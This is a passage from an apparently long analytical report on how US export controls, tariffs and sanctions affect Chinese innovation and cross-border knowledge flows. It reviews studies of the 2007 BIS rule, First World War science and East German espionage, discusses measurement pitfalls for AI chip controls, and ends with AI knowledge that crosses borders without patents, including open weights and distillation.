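asinh(y) = ln(y + √(y² + 1))

With this function, the size of the effect depends on the units. When a company starts to spend on research, the function's value jumps from zero, and the jump is larger if the spending is recorded in yuan than in thousands of yuan. The published coefficients imply that recording the same spending in units a thousand times smaller would change the 49% rise to about 90%. The 3.6-point increase from 32% of companies does not depend on the units.

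The import estimates are probably too large because of how Liu and colleagues chose the two groups. A factory that buys an American lathe every five years and bought its last one in 2005 would probably buy none in 2008, with or without an export control. A comparison company bought no controlled goods before 2007, so its purchases of them could only rise. The method would therefore show a fall even if the rule had no effect.

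Liu and colleagues also compared imports of controlled and dropped goods directly, which avoids this problem. Imports of the controlled goods again fell, but with only 77 products the estimates are imprecise, and none is significant at the usual 5% level. The rule probably reduced imports, but it is uncertain by how much.

### Were the dropped goods a fair comparison?

BIS chose which goods to drop based on, in order of importance, a product's military usefulness, the size of American exports and whether other countries sold it. Each of these could be related to later innovation. China's government had reasons to support research on militarily useful goods whatever the United States did. If a product was hard to buy outside the United States, Chinese companies may already have had more reason to develop their own.

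The goods on the two lists also differ. BIS kept jet engines, computer-controlled machine tools, telecoms equipment and lasers, and dropped diagnostic reagents, glass rods and textile machinery, among others. The main model adjusts for trends in each county but not in each industry, so if Chinese electronics companies increased their patenting faster than textile companies after 2007 for reasons unrelated to the controls, the estimate would include that difference.

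The product codes are also much broader than the rule. They include all laptops, ball bearings and headphones, but BIS controlled only particular types of equipment within such categories. Some companies counted as affected may never have bought anything that needed a licence. Including them would normally make the estimated effect too small, but it also makes the comparison closer to one between industries.

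Some evidence supports the design. Research spending and patenting in the two groups followed similar paths before 2007, and the results changed little when Liu and colleagues controlled for state ownership, tariffs and trade in each industry. They also tried two other methods. One matched each affected company with a comparison company of similar size, growth, research spending and patenting. The other, synthetic difference-in-differences, weighted the comparison companies so that their earlier trend resembled that of the affected ones. The table gives the coefficients on the asinh scale.

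| Outcome | Main model | Matched companies | Synthetic difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending | 0.395 | 0.095, not distinguishable from zero | 0.320 |
| All patent applications | 0.096 | 0.329 | 0.047, not distinguishable from zero |
| Related applications | 0.026 | 0.181 | 0.028, significant only at the 10% level |
| Inventors | 0.090 | 0.342 | 0.074, significant only at the 10% level |

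All the estimates are positive, but the rise in research spending is uncertain with one method, and the rise in total patenting is uncertain with the other. The synthetic method is less precise, partly because it uses only companies with data for every year, which leaves about a third of the observations.

### Suppliers that patented four times as much

Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods increased their related patent applications by an estimated 361% relative to suppliers of the dropped goods. The starting point was very low, so this means an increase from about 2 applications a year per 100 suppliers to about 9.

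Liu and colleagues had no data on who supplied whom before 2014, so they assumed that the 2014 links had existed earlier. If a toolmaker invented a substitute for an American grinding machine in 2010 and won an affected factory as a customer, it would appear in the 2014 data as a supplier of controlled goods. A toolmaker that failed to invent one might not appear at all. This selection could produce a rise in patents even if the rule had not caused any supplier to innovate.

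Counting only patents related to the controlled goods adds to the problem. Toolmakers mostly patent tools, and makers of textile machinery mostly patent textile machinery, so if both double their patenting, only the toolmakers' patents count. The suppliers' total applications did not rise detectably relative to the comparison group, so the 361% may partly reflect ordinary growth in each supplier's own field.

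### More patents with less foreign technology

Even if the 2007 rule caused more patenting, Chinese companies may not have learned more from abroad. Liu and colleagues did not measure citations, and the new patents may cover substitutes for goods that the companies could no longer buy.

The patents also do not show that the companies caught up. Relative to the comparison group, sales at affected companies fell by about 3.4% and capital by 5.7%, although the fall in sales is only weakly significant. The patent counts include utility models, a type of Chinese patent that does not require a full examination. Invention patents that China's patent office later granted also rose, so the increase probably did not consist only of poor applications, but a patented invention can be new and still not be as good as the American product it replaces.

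Other restrictions on trade have also encouraged substitutes. Liu and colleagues cite research finding that a blockade during the Napoleonic Wars led French manufacturers to adopt mechanised cotton spinning. China's cuts to its rare earth export quotas in 2010 had a similar effect on foreign industries that used these metals.

### Scientists cut off by the First World War

The First World War interrupted the flow of scientific ideas between countries. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measures the delay using the stamps that Harvard's librarians put on arriving journals. A German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before the war, about 500 days in 1917 and still about 100 days in the early 1920s. The British journal *Nature* took 10 days before the war and 27 during it. After the war, Allied scientists organised a boycott that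 kept Germans out of many international conferences until 1926.

Iaria and colleagues examined 35,126 papers published between 1905 and 1930 by scientists in the Allied countries and in Germany and its allies. For each paper, they calculated the shares of references to work from the previous five years that came from the scientists' own country, from other countries on the same side and from the enemy side. After 1914, the enemy share fell by 0.22 relative to the home share. Flynn and colleagues later adapted this method to study Chinese citations of American papers.

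Iaria and colleagues describe the fall as a decline of about 85%, but that overstates how much the enemy share itself fell. The 0.22 includes the rise in the home share as well as the fall in the enemy share. Since the three shares add up to about 1, their levels can be calculated. Before the war, the enemy share was about 0.35 below the home share, h, and the share from the same side was about 0.47 below it:

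h + (h − 0.35) + (h − 0.47) = 1

This gives a home share of about 61% and an enemy share of about 26%. The enemy share was lowest at the end of the war, when gaps of about 0.71 and 0.64 put it at only about 7%, a fall of roughly 70%. Its average from 1915 to 1930 was a little less than 50% below its earlier level.

Two results suggest that scientists cited less new enemy research mostly because they did not know about it. Citations to the enemy's prewar papers, which were already in their libraries, did not fall, as they should have if scientists had been refusing to cite the enemy. Papers from neutral countries also showed no similar drop in foreign citations.

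The loss of access also reduced scientists' output. Iaria and colleagues compared fields that had relied on leading research from the other side with fields that had relied on leading research from home. American biochemists, for example, had depended heavily on German research, while American biologists had not. The estimates imply that the biochemists' yearly output of papers fell by about 33% after 1914, relative to the biologists'. In fields like biochemistry, the chance of writing a paper that led to a Nobel Prize nomination fell by about as much as its entire prewar level, though this estimate is less certain because such papers were so rare.

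Losing access to research did about twice as much damage to scientists who relied on the most cited 1% of papers as to those who relied on the top 3%. The affected scientists' output had not recovered by 1930, four years after the boycott ended.

War disrupts science in many other ways, but several checks make those disruptions a less likely explanation. The results held when Iaria and colleagues excluded chemists, many of whom worked on weapons, and when they adjusted for war deaths and for trends in each field on each side. The decline also appeared among scientists in the United States, where no battles took place, though the evidence there is weaker.

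### East German spies and the missing citations

During the Cold War, Western countries restricted exports of advanced technology to the communist bloc through a committee called CoCom. East Germany responded partly by stealing technology it could not buy. Its informants included engineers at West German companies and an employee of the American chipmaker Texas Instruments. An engineer who used a stolen design had good reason not to cite it, so patent citations are a poor measure of how much technology was transferred this way.

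Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used the records of the Stasi, the East German security service, to test whether sectors that received more information narrowed their gap with West Germany in total factor productivity over the following years. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. The Stasi archive lists each piece of information by date, source and keywords. The published study matched 151,627 pieces to 16 sectors of the economy, according to the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020).

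Without espionage, East German productivity relative to West German productivity would have been an estimated 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. Most of the benefit came from a few valuable pieces of information, and sectors closer to the West German level gained more.

An earlier version, Glitz and Meyersson's *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2017), has different headline figures but gives more detail on the method. Spies may have concentrated on sectors that East Germany already expected to improve. To address this possibility, Glitz and Meyersson used the informants already active in 1970, before later changes in priorities, to predict the flow of information. Using this prediction, the estimated benefit was slightly larger. The information also had no clear relation to the productivity of 18 other Western countries relative to West Germany, as expected if only East Germany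 was using it.

The working paper also finds that espionage tended to replace East Germany's own research, as measured by patents. A large amount of Western technology was still arriving, but a researcher with only patent data might have concluded that export controls were working, because East Germany was inventing less and showed few signs of using Western technology.

But East Germany did not catch up. Computers and electronics were the spies' main target, yet the productivity gap in that sector was still 416% in 1989. Without espionage, it would have been an estimated 562%, according to the working paper.

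### Russia since 2022

The sanctions on Russia, a more recent case, include broad bans on technology exports, but changes to the patent system make their effects hard to measure with patents. In March 2022 the American and European patent offices broke off cooperation with Rospatent, the Russian office. The American office also stopped offering faster examination based on Rospatent's decisions. Russian inventions may therefore take longer to receive American patents, which would lower the number of recent grants even if Russian companies applied as often as before.

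The same month, Russia's government decided that patent owners from countries it considered unfriendly would no longer receive compensation when it authorised the use of their inventions without their consent. The Austin company therefore has less reason to patent its cooling system in Russia. As with American filings in China, a fall in patent families could coincide with more local use of the technology.

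Evidence on scientific ties is easier to interpret. Ganguli and MacGarvie (2025) report in *Science Without Borders* that the European Union suspended cooperation with Russian public research bodies and the United States moved to end federally funded projects with Russian government institutes. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, ended its cooperation with Russian institutes in November 2024. Among Russia's international papers, the shares with Chinese and Indian co-authors have grown, while the shares with American and German co-authors have fallen. This is evidence of broken collaboration, though Russian scientists can still read most of what their former partners publish.

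Liu and colleagues cite two studies of Russian companies. Egorov and others (2025) found that export bans after the 2022 invasion reduced imports and hurt Russian companies, but they did not examine innovation. Nigmatulina found that Russian companies sanctioned after the 2014 annexation of Crimea benefited because the government subsidized them. A rise in patenting at a sanctioned company could likewise come from state support.

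### Which lessons apply to AI?

The 2007 rule suggests that patenting can rise when a company loses access to foreign equipment. That may well apply to Chinese companies that make chips or chipmaking tools. But a laboratory that cannot buy AI chips needs computing power, and new patents provide it only if a factory can use them to make enough good chips. Buyers also had more alternatives in 2007. Before the rule, 46% of the importers in Liu and colleagues' data bought controlled goods from countries other than the United States in a given year, while 27% bought them from the United States. American companies design most leading AI chips, and the Netherlands now also restricts exports of some chipmaking machines.

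The productivity losses from the First World War are a poor guide to the effect of chip controls, because Chinese researchers can still read American papers and patents. These losses would be more relevant if governments restricted publication or if scientists stopped meeting. Meeting helps ideas spread even when the papers are available. Ganguli and MacGarvie describe earlier research which found that scientists who emigrated from the Soviet Union increased citations to Soviet-era work. Having fewer Chinese researchers in American laboratories could therefore slow the spread of published ideas.

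The wartime citation test is easier to apply to AI export controls. Researchers could compare how often Chinese scientists cite American AI papers published before October 2022 with how often they cite those published after. If citations to the older papers stayed steady while citations to the newer ones fell, political caution would be a less likely explanation for the drop. The test could not show whether the drop came from lost contact or from a change in what Chinese scientists work on.

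Export controls can push a country to acquire technology through channels that patents do not record, as they did in East Germany, and the same could happen with AI. However, the 13.3% estimate should not be applied to China. The Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* points out that East Germany had a planned economy, faced a much wider embargo and used older methods of spying. It also had few legal ways to obtain Western technology, whereas Chinese AI companies can still buy some American chips, hire people with foreign experience and read published research.

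## Why is it hard to attribute a change to the export controls?

A change that follows an export control may have several causes, including tariffs, and other problems can hide a real effect. After the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, the Chinese companies most exposed to them filed fewer patents, and their patents became less similar to American ones. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Market Contraction and Innovation Divergence*, estimated these effects separately from those of export controls and sanctions. A researcher who ignored the tariffs could have attributed both changes to the export controls.

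### Other events in the same years

A simple comparison of the years before and after a control cannot separate the control's effects from those of other changes in the same period. The American controls overlapped with tariffs, the Justice Department's China Initiative and new visa limits from 2018, the pandemic from 2020, and Chinese programmes for technological self-reliance. *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade* finds that flows of technology between countries are far more sensitive to political distance than trade in goods is, and that this became more pronounced after 2017. Citations and joint inventions might therefore have fallen even if BIS had imposed no controls.

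Tariffs, visa limits and political tension also weaken ties between the countries, so they make the export controls seem to have reduced knowledge flows more than they did. Chinese research subsidies raise patent counts, which can hide a loss of inventive output from the controls.

Some of those subsidies were a response to the controls. Suppose a control reduces a chip company's output by 20 patents a year, and Beijing then funds research that produces 15 new ones. The control's total effect is a loss of 5 patents, but a researcher who compares only companies with equal subsidies will find a loss of 20. A study has to specify whether it estimates the total effect on Chinese invention or how much the company needed the goods it lost.

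Patent counts moved in different directions during the pandemic. *US Patent Grants Dropped 7.5% Amid Pandemic In 2021* (Davis, 2022) reports that American grants fell by 7.5% in 2021 but applications by only 1%. International applications grew in both 2020 and 2021, according to The News International's *Global patent filings surged to record high in 2021*. But the pandemic stopped most travel to and from China until early 2023, so it probably caused part of any fall in joint inventions after the listings of 2019 and 2020. Comparing American-Chinese collaboration with German-Chinese collaboration would help separate the pandemic's effect from that of the listings, because China's closed borders affected both.

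OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than eight weeks after the October 2022 chip rules, and companies everywhere began to file more AI patents. Suppose this surge would have doubled Chinese AI filings from 1,000 to 2,000 a year, but a chip shortage caused by the rules kept them to 1,800. If filings in other fields stayed the same, a comparison with those fields would show 800 extra AI patents after the rules, although the rules had reduced the number by 200. It would be better to compare Chinese AI filings with those of a country that could still buy the chips. If South Korea's AI filings doubled over the same years, this comparison would correctly show that Chinese filings were 10% lower than they would have been without the rules.

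### Tariffs, export controls and sanctions side by side

Ma and colleagues studied 2,669 companies on China's stock exchanges that had applied for at least one patent. They took each company's averages for 2014 to 2017 and for 2018 to 2021, and estimated

change in outcome = β₁ × change in US tariffs + β₂ × change in Chinese tariffs + β₃ × change in US export controls + β₄ × (on the Entity List) + company characteristics + industry effects + error

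A company's exposure to American tariffs is the average tariff on the products it exported to the United States from 2014 to 2016. Using old trade data prevents later changes in exports from affecting the measure. The company's exposure to export controls is the average number of Commerce Control List entries covering each product it imported in those years.

To measure similarity, Ma and colleagues turned each patent's abstract into a list of word frequencies, with less weight on common words. They then compared Chinese and American patents in the same technology class with the formula

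similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a and b are the two lists. The result is 1 if both abstracts use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no words in common. The main results use American patents from the previous five years. The table gives the estimates, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Policy | Patent applications | Research spending | Similarity to US patents |
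|---|---|---|---|
| US tariffs | −1.088 (0.189) | −0.951 (0.534) | −0.258 (0.111) |
| Chinese tariffs | −0.339 (0.320) | 0.713 (0.872) | 0.081 (0.177) |
| US export controls | −0.411 (0.213) | −0.836 (0.499) | −0.100 (0.121) |
| Entity List | 0.166 (0.100) | −0.298 (0.276) | −0.036 (0.102) |

A 10-percentage-point increase in American tariffs reduced patent applications by about 11%, research spending by about 10% and similarity by 2.6% of its average. Export controls also reduced patenting and research spending, but these two estimates are significant only at the 10% level. The Entity List had no detectable effect on any of the three outcomes.

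The export control estimates depend on very little variation. The average company's exposure to American tariffs rose by about 6 points, which implies a loss of about 6% of its patents. Its exposure to export controls rose only from 1.43 to 1.44 entries, which implies a loss of 0.4%, so the result must come from a few companies whose exposure changed much more. The measure is also crude, because a product under two entries counts twice even if a licence for it is no harder to get. The data end in 2021 and do not cover the October 2022 chip rules.

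The tariff results also suggest that a fall in the use of recent foreign research may not mean that researchers have lost access to it. In the First World War, a fall in citations to new enemy research but not to older research suggested that scientists had lost access to the new work. Tariffs don't stop anyone from reading a patent, yet the similarity of Chinese companies' patents to American patents from the previous three years fell by 2.7 to 2.9% for every 10 percentage points of tariffs, compared with 2.1% for American patents four or five years old. The difference is small relative to the margin of error, but Ma and colleagues have a plausible explanation. Chinese companies that expected to sell less in America had less reason to keep up with the latest American products. In their model, this loss of demand accounts for about a fifth of the total fall in similarity.

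A regression can separate the effects of several policies only if different companies are exposed to different policies. If every company that sold routers to America also bought American chips, no regression could separate the effects of the tariffs from those of the controls. Fukao, Hayakawa and colleagues take another approach with trade data, matching the controlled products to detailed customs codes and comparing the change in American exports to China from 2017 to 2021 with the change in exports to other countries.

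### China's patent subsidies

From 1999, Chinese local governments paid companies and universities to apply for patents, and 29 of 30 provinces had such a programme by 2007. *Patent statistics* (Dang and Motohashi, 2013) found that subsidies for filing fees led to more low-quality applications and a smaller share of applications being granted. Rewards for granted patents raised that share, but applicants also wrote narrower claims, which are easier to get approved and usually worth less. Another version of the paper estimates that the subsidies may have increased a typical company's applications by 23%.

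In January 2021 China's patent office told local governments to stop subsidising patent applications by the end of June. They could still reward granted patents, but with no more than half of the official fees, according to China IPR's blog post *CNIPA's Notice on Cancelling Patent Subsidies* (2021). They had to cut the remaining payments by at least 25 percentage points a year and end them by 2025, according to Xinhua's *China to end patent subsidies by 2025* (2022).

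The withdrawal of patent subsidies can distort a difference-in-differences comparison if one group relied on them more than the other. Suppose companies off the Entity List filed 50 applications a year, 10 of them only to collect subsidies, while companies on the list filed 50, none for that reason. Without subsidies, the unlisted companies file 40 and the listed ones still file 50. The Entity List would then appear to have increased listed companies' applications by 10 a year. If the listed companies had instead been the ones filing for subsidies, the list would appear to have reduced their applications by 10.

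*Trading Quality for Quantity?* reports a rise in patenting that was almost as large when the years after 2021 were excluded, so the first kind of bias can explain only a small part of it.

Researchers also can't assume that patenting changed abruptly in June 2021. The notice may not have bound other ministries, and the city of Sanya later announced new patent awards despite it, according to the National Law Review. Companies that qualified as high-tech, partly by owning intellectual property, still paid 15% income tax instead of 25%. Chinese applications for invention patents rose by about 32% between 2020 and 2025, according to China IP Law Update's *China 2025 Patent Filing Trends*.

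One remedy is to count only granted patents. Dang and Motohashi found that subsidies did not affect the trend in grants, particularly those to businesses. But grant counts also depend on how fast the patent office works. Its average examination time fell from 20 months at the end of 2020 to 15 months five years later, according to CNIPA's *China Reports Rise in Patents and Stronger IP Enforcement*. The office would have processed about 65 months' worth of applications in those 60 months, which by itself raises grants by about 8%. In 2025, total grants fell by 16%. China IP Law Update's *CNIPA Releases 2025 Statistics* (2026) suggests as possible reasons a crackdown on irregular applications and stricter examination of utility models. Grants of utility models fell by 27%, compared with 7% for invention patents. Researchers can reduce these problems by counting only invention patents and sorting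 them by filing date.

Another remedy is to count Chinese applications abroad. China IPR's *Using and Misusing Chinese Patent Data* (2026) argues that these cost more and that domestic subsidies are less likely to influence them. This helps, but local governments also paid for patents granted abroad. The National Law Review suggests that such payments may explain why South Africa, where patents are cheap, became a leading destination for Chinese applications. Chinese filings at major foreign offices also fell after the subsidies ended, according to Managing IP's *Data*. And foreign filings leave out almost all Chinese inventions. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) finds that only 1% of Chinese patents belong to families that include an American application.

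A third option is to estimate a patent's value from how its owner's share price moves around the grant date. A patent that a company filed only for a subsidy should hardly move the price. Fang and colleagues used this method and found that Chinese AI patents were worth more than other Chinese patents. However, it covers only publicly traded companies, and news about sanctions can move the same share prices.

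### BIS does not choose its targets at random

BIS tends to restrict companies because they are important. Crosignani and colleagues describe three cases. Huawei had become the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment before BIS listed it for violating sanctions on Iran. BIS listed the chipmaker SMIC for its ties to the Chinese military, and the memory chipmaker Jinhua around the time American prosecutors charged it with stealing trade secrets from its rival Micron. Companies like these may already have been growing faster than others and might have kept doing so. That would hide any damage from the controls or make the controls seem to help. Where Ma and colleagues estimate a positive effect from the Entity List, they suspect this kind of selection.

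Selection can also exaggerate the damage. If BIS notices a company after an unusually good year, the next year will probably be worse with or without a control. Suppose a company usually files 100 patent applications a year, files 140 in the year before its listing, and then returns to 100. Comparing the years before and after the listing would show a drop of 40 applications that the listing didn't cause.

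Matching helps if researchers compare companies' patent growth over several years, not just their latest patent counts. Researchers can also run a placebo test on years before the policy. Ma and colleagues tested whether companies' later tariff changes were related to how their patenting had changed between 2012–2014 and 2015–2017. They found no significant effect, so the companies that later faced higher tariffs probably did not already have a different patenting trend. A similar test for the Entity List would show whether companies that BIS later listed were already patenting more. It couldn't account for promising inventions still in the laboratory if BIS knew about them and the researchers did not.

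Another option is to compare companies on the list with companies that BIS listed later, since both groups attracted its attention. But the companies listed later may have expected to be listed.

### Stockpiling and early adaptation

Companies often know that a restriction is coming. BIS disclosed a draft of its 2007 China rule 11 months before the final version, which gave Chinese factories time to buy extra machines. Liu and colleagues use 2006 as the base year in their year-by-year results. If factories stockpiled in 2006, imports would have dropped in 2007 even without any licence refusals, and the rule's effect on imports would look too large. If some of those factories also started to develop substitutes in 2006, the rule's effect on research would look too small.

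Ma and colleagues found signs that the affected companies anticipated the tariffs. Their patenting began to fall in 2017, when the American government opened an investigation into Chinese technology practices and trade talks broke down. The study's base period, 2014 to 2017, includes that year, so the estimated effect is probably too small. If a company filed 100 patents a year until 2016, 90 in 2017 and 80 a year from 2018, its average for the base period would be 97.5, and the measured fall would be 17.5 instead of 20.

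An early fall can also mean that a company was already declining for other reasons. To distinguish this from anticipation, researchers can compare the start of the fall with the date the news became public. A fall that began within months of a draft rule is better evidence of anticipation than one that began years earlier.

Stockpiles also delay the effects. A laboratory that buys two years' worth of chips before a control can continue its research for two years, and another 18 months pass before its next patent applications become public. A study that ends by then will find no effect. The best remedy is to start the base period before the first public news of the control, leave out the months between that news and the control itself, and follow the companies until their stockpiles run out.

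### Comparison groups that the controls also change

Suppose American applicants filed the following numbers of inventions abroad before and after an export control.

| Place of filing | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 100 | 80 | −20 |
| Japan | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Europe | 100 | 110 | +10 |

The estimated reduction in filings in China due to the control is 10 if Japan is the comparison and 30 if Europe is. We can't tell from the arithmetic alone which estimate is right.

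Suppose that after an export control, American companies' patent filings fall by 20 in China and by 10 in Japan, but rise from 100 to 110 in Europe. If the companies moved 10 filings from China to Europe because of the control, the true effect on China is a fall of 20. Comparing China with Europe would give a fall of 30, because it counts the 10 diverted filings twice. Comparing China with Japan would give a fall of 10, which is correct if a global downturn reduced filings in both countries. But if American companies invented less because they had lost Chinese customers, the control also caused the fall in Japan, and subtracting that fall hides half of the loss in China.

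Yang and colleagues found that Chinese patent filings fell in Europe as well as in the United States, so using Europe as the comparison makes the US decline look smaller. American suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, so a study that compares listed companies with those customers can underestimate the damage.

Some unlisted companies gain from export controls. After the 2007 rule, Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods patented more, so including them in the comparison group would make listed companies look worse. Ma and colleagues found a similar benefit from China's own tariffs on American goods, with companies in the protected technologies filing more patents. Their corresponding estimate for export controls was close to zero, but its margin of error was too wide to rule out a large effect.

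When a policy affects a whole industry, no comparison group is certain to be unaffected. Researchers can sort the unlisted companies into suppliers, customers, competitors and companies with no known link to the listed ones, and report an estimate for each group. If the estimates are similar, spillovers are probably small. If they differ, the unlinked companies are the best comparison group, although they may be the least similar to the listed ones.

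### Why "no significant change" need not mean "no effect"

A result is statistically significant if the estimate is large relative to its standard error, which measures how much it would vary by chance. The smallest true effect that a study has an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% level is about

(1.96 + 0.84) × standard error

An estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant, and adding the 0.84 raises the chance of reaching that level from 50% to 80%.

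Ma and colleagues found no significant effect of the Entity List on similarity to American patents. The standard error was 0.102, so the smallest effect they could reliably detect was about 0.29 (2.8 × 0.102), which is 29% of the average similarity and 11 times the effect of a 10-point tariff increase. They would have missed an effect half that size about 70% of the time. Their estimate for research spending is even less informative, because its 95% confidence interval runs from a 57% fall to a 28% rise.

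The main reason is that few of the companies were on the list. Only 2.4% of the sample, or about 64 companies, were under sanctions. The standard error is roughly proportional to

√(1/listed companies + 1/other companies)

so doubling the number of other companies would reduce it by less than 1%. To detect a 10% fall in patenting with an 80% chance, the study would need about 530 listed companies. Crosignani and colleagues counted only 497 Chinese corporations on the three BIS lists they used, and could match only 92 Chinese organisations to their data on customers and suppliers. Other studies are smaller still. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites research by Andreas Schumacher that found no harm to innovation from the chip controls across thirty firms. With thirty firms, only a very large effect would stand out from ordinary variation.

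Small studies can also exaggerate the effects they do find. Suppose a listing really reduces patenting by 10%, close to the main estimate by Cao and colleagues. A study with the standard error reported by Ma and colleagues, 0.100, would get a significant estimate only about 18% of the time, and only if it showed a fall of at least 18%, nearly twice the true effect. If journals publish mostly significant results, readers will mostly see the exaggerated estimates.

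Testing many outcomes makes chance findings more likely. A researcher might test patents, citations, grants, joint inventions and research spending, each in several AI fields. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing a few main outcomes before they see the data, or by requiring stronger evidence from each test.

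Estimates of the controls' effect have to account for companies being listed at different times and for years in which a company has no patents. Crosignani and colleagues build a separate dataset for each round of listings, covering the three years before and after it. They compare the affected companies only with those that no earlier round had affected. For outcomes that are often zero, they use a Poisson model. If they used ln(1 + patents) instead, an increase from 0 patents to 1 would count about 70 times as much as an increase from 100 to 101.

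### What would a convincing test look like?

The best natural comparison is between products just inside and just outside a legal limit, such as the goods that BIS dropped from its 2007 rule. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how the AI chip controls set such limits through performance thresholds. A laboratory that relied on chips slightly above the October 2022 threshold probably resembled one that relied on chips slightly below it, but only the first would have needed a licence to buy more.

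Laboratories that used permitted chips are a useful comparison group only if those chips were on sale before the rule. Nvidia designed the H800 to fall below the rule's threshold, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its V3 and R1 models, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). A laboratory that used H800s had already adapted to the controls, so it can't show what would have happened without them. DeepSeek also had to work around the chip's lower bandwidth, as *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) explains, so using the permitted chip may itself have led to new inventions.

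Researchers could identify which chips each laboratory used from the hardware that its papers reported before October 2022. The study would then need several further steps:

1. Check whether the laboratories above the threshold actually lost computing power. Some had stockpiles, and others could rent chips in foreign data centres. If they lost nothing, stable patenting would show that the control had failed to restrict them, not that chips don't matter for invention.
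2. Choose the outcomes in advance, for example the share of patents with at least one applicant citation to recent American work, the number of granted inventions and the number of joint inventions. Examiner citations should be a separate outcome.
3. Calculate the smallest detectable effect before starting. Using only laboratories very close to the threshold makes the two groups more alike but leaves fewer of them.
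4. Follow the inventions for several years. Those first filed by October 2025, three years after the rule, will all be public only in April 2027, and their citations will take longer.

It is hard to compare laboratories above and below the limit because BIS redrew the thresholds in October 2023, so laboratories below the limit in 2022 may have been above it a year later. Researchers could use this change as a second test. If losing access to chips reduced citations among the first laboratories affected after 2022, those that lost access in 2023 should show a similar fall about a year later.

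The January 2026 decision on H200 exports makes it possible to test the effect of loosening the controls. If a shortage of chips reduced a laboratory's citations to American work, those citations should recover once it can buy H200s. Most patent applications that could show a recovery will not become public before July 2027.

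## What AI knowledge crosses borders without leaving a patent record?

OpenAI had 35 patent filings worldwide in late 2025, according to WIPO's *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity*, while Alphabet, Microsoft and Tencent had thousands. A Chinese laboratory that learned a great deal from OpenAI would have almost no OpenAI patents to cite. AI developers learn from each other through papers, downloadable models, the output of rival models, rented computers and people who change jobs. Trade records, computing estimates and model scores cover some of what patents miss, but none measures knowledge directly.

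### What developers leave unpatented

To get a patent, a company has to publish its invention, so it has little reason to patent one that rivals could copy undetected. Suppose the Hangzhou company finds a way of ordering its training data that cuts computing costs by a tenth. If it patents the method, competitors can read about it and use it in their own data centres, which the company cannot inspect. Their finished models would reveal little about how they were trained, so the company has good reason to keep the method secret.

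Other knowledge would be hard to patent. Engineers learn from experience which settings keep a training run on thousands of chips from failing, and they may never write it down. A collection of training data is not an invention. Copyright protects code automatically, so a developer doesn't need a patent to stop others from copying it line by line.

### Patent counts and technical strength

The patent data company IFI Claims counted the AI patent applications that companies made in the United States in 2025. Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026) and Digital Science's *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* report these figures:

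| Company | US applications, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Samsung | 682 |
| Google | 671 |
| Microsoft | 585 |
| OpenAI | 27 |
| Anthropic | 7 |
| Alibaba | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 0 |
| xAI | 0 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the strongest publicly available models, but OpenAI and Anthropic together filed only 5% as many patent applications as Google. DeepSeek also has a small portfolio in China, its home country, with four granted patents and ten pending applications, according to China Innovation Watch.

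IFI Claims released its figures in July 2026, when most applications filed in 2025 had not yet been published. The figures therefore probably cover applications published in 2025, which companies mostly filed in 2023 and 2024. If so, they would not show a recent change of strategy.

Some of the largest owners of generative AI patents are not known for leading models. The insurer Ping An has 2,240 patent families, according to China IP Law Update's *WIPO Data Shows China's Generative AI Patent Surge Outpacing the World*. That is about twice the 1,083 that Foley & Lardner's *Global AI Patent Surge* (2026) lists for Alphabet. In WIPO's *Top Generative AI Patent Trends in 2025*, China's main electricity grid company ranks just above Alphabet, and OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek are not in the top ten.

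When OpenAI began in 2015, it promised to share any patents with the world, as *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts. Its first six US patents and applications appeared in early 2024. Mondaq's *WIPO Issues a Patent Landscape Report on Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* relays a suggestion that OpenAI had been relying on trade secrets. This fits what it has patented since, mostly product features such as image generation and text editing rather than the design of its models. But it remains an inference, because a company with few inventions could have the same patent count as one with many secrets.

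### Papers and downloadable models

In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described training a model on answers from OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI first released that September. Papers can record such exchanges long before patents do, but only if the researchers choose to publish.

Engineers can run, test and adapt a downloadable model without reading a patent or a paper. Meta released Llama 2 for download in July 2023, and Google and OpenAI have since released some models this way too. Most developers of such models publish only the weights, not the training data or code, so someone who downloads a model gets its abilities but has to work out much of the method behind them.

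These models also carry knowledge from China to the United States. An American start-up can build on Alibaba's Qwen without citing an Alibaba patent. Fedasiuk (2026) predicts in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. If so, Americans could lose access to them without any change in how often American patents cite Chinese patents.

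Download counts can show interest in a model, but they are a rough measure of learning. One company may download the same model hundreds of times for its servers, while another downloads it once and shares it with a thousand engineers.

### Training on another model's answers

In distillation, developers collect answers from a strong "teacher" model and use them to train a smaller "student" model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents about the practice. The Jiao Tong researchers selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and built 10,750 training examples for Qwen2.5-72B. They could then reuse the examples without paying OpenAI for new answers.

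Companies have described similar work. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers reported using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for groups of AI agents that solve programming problems together, then trained a smaller model on the plans.

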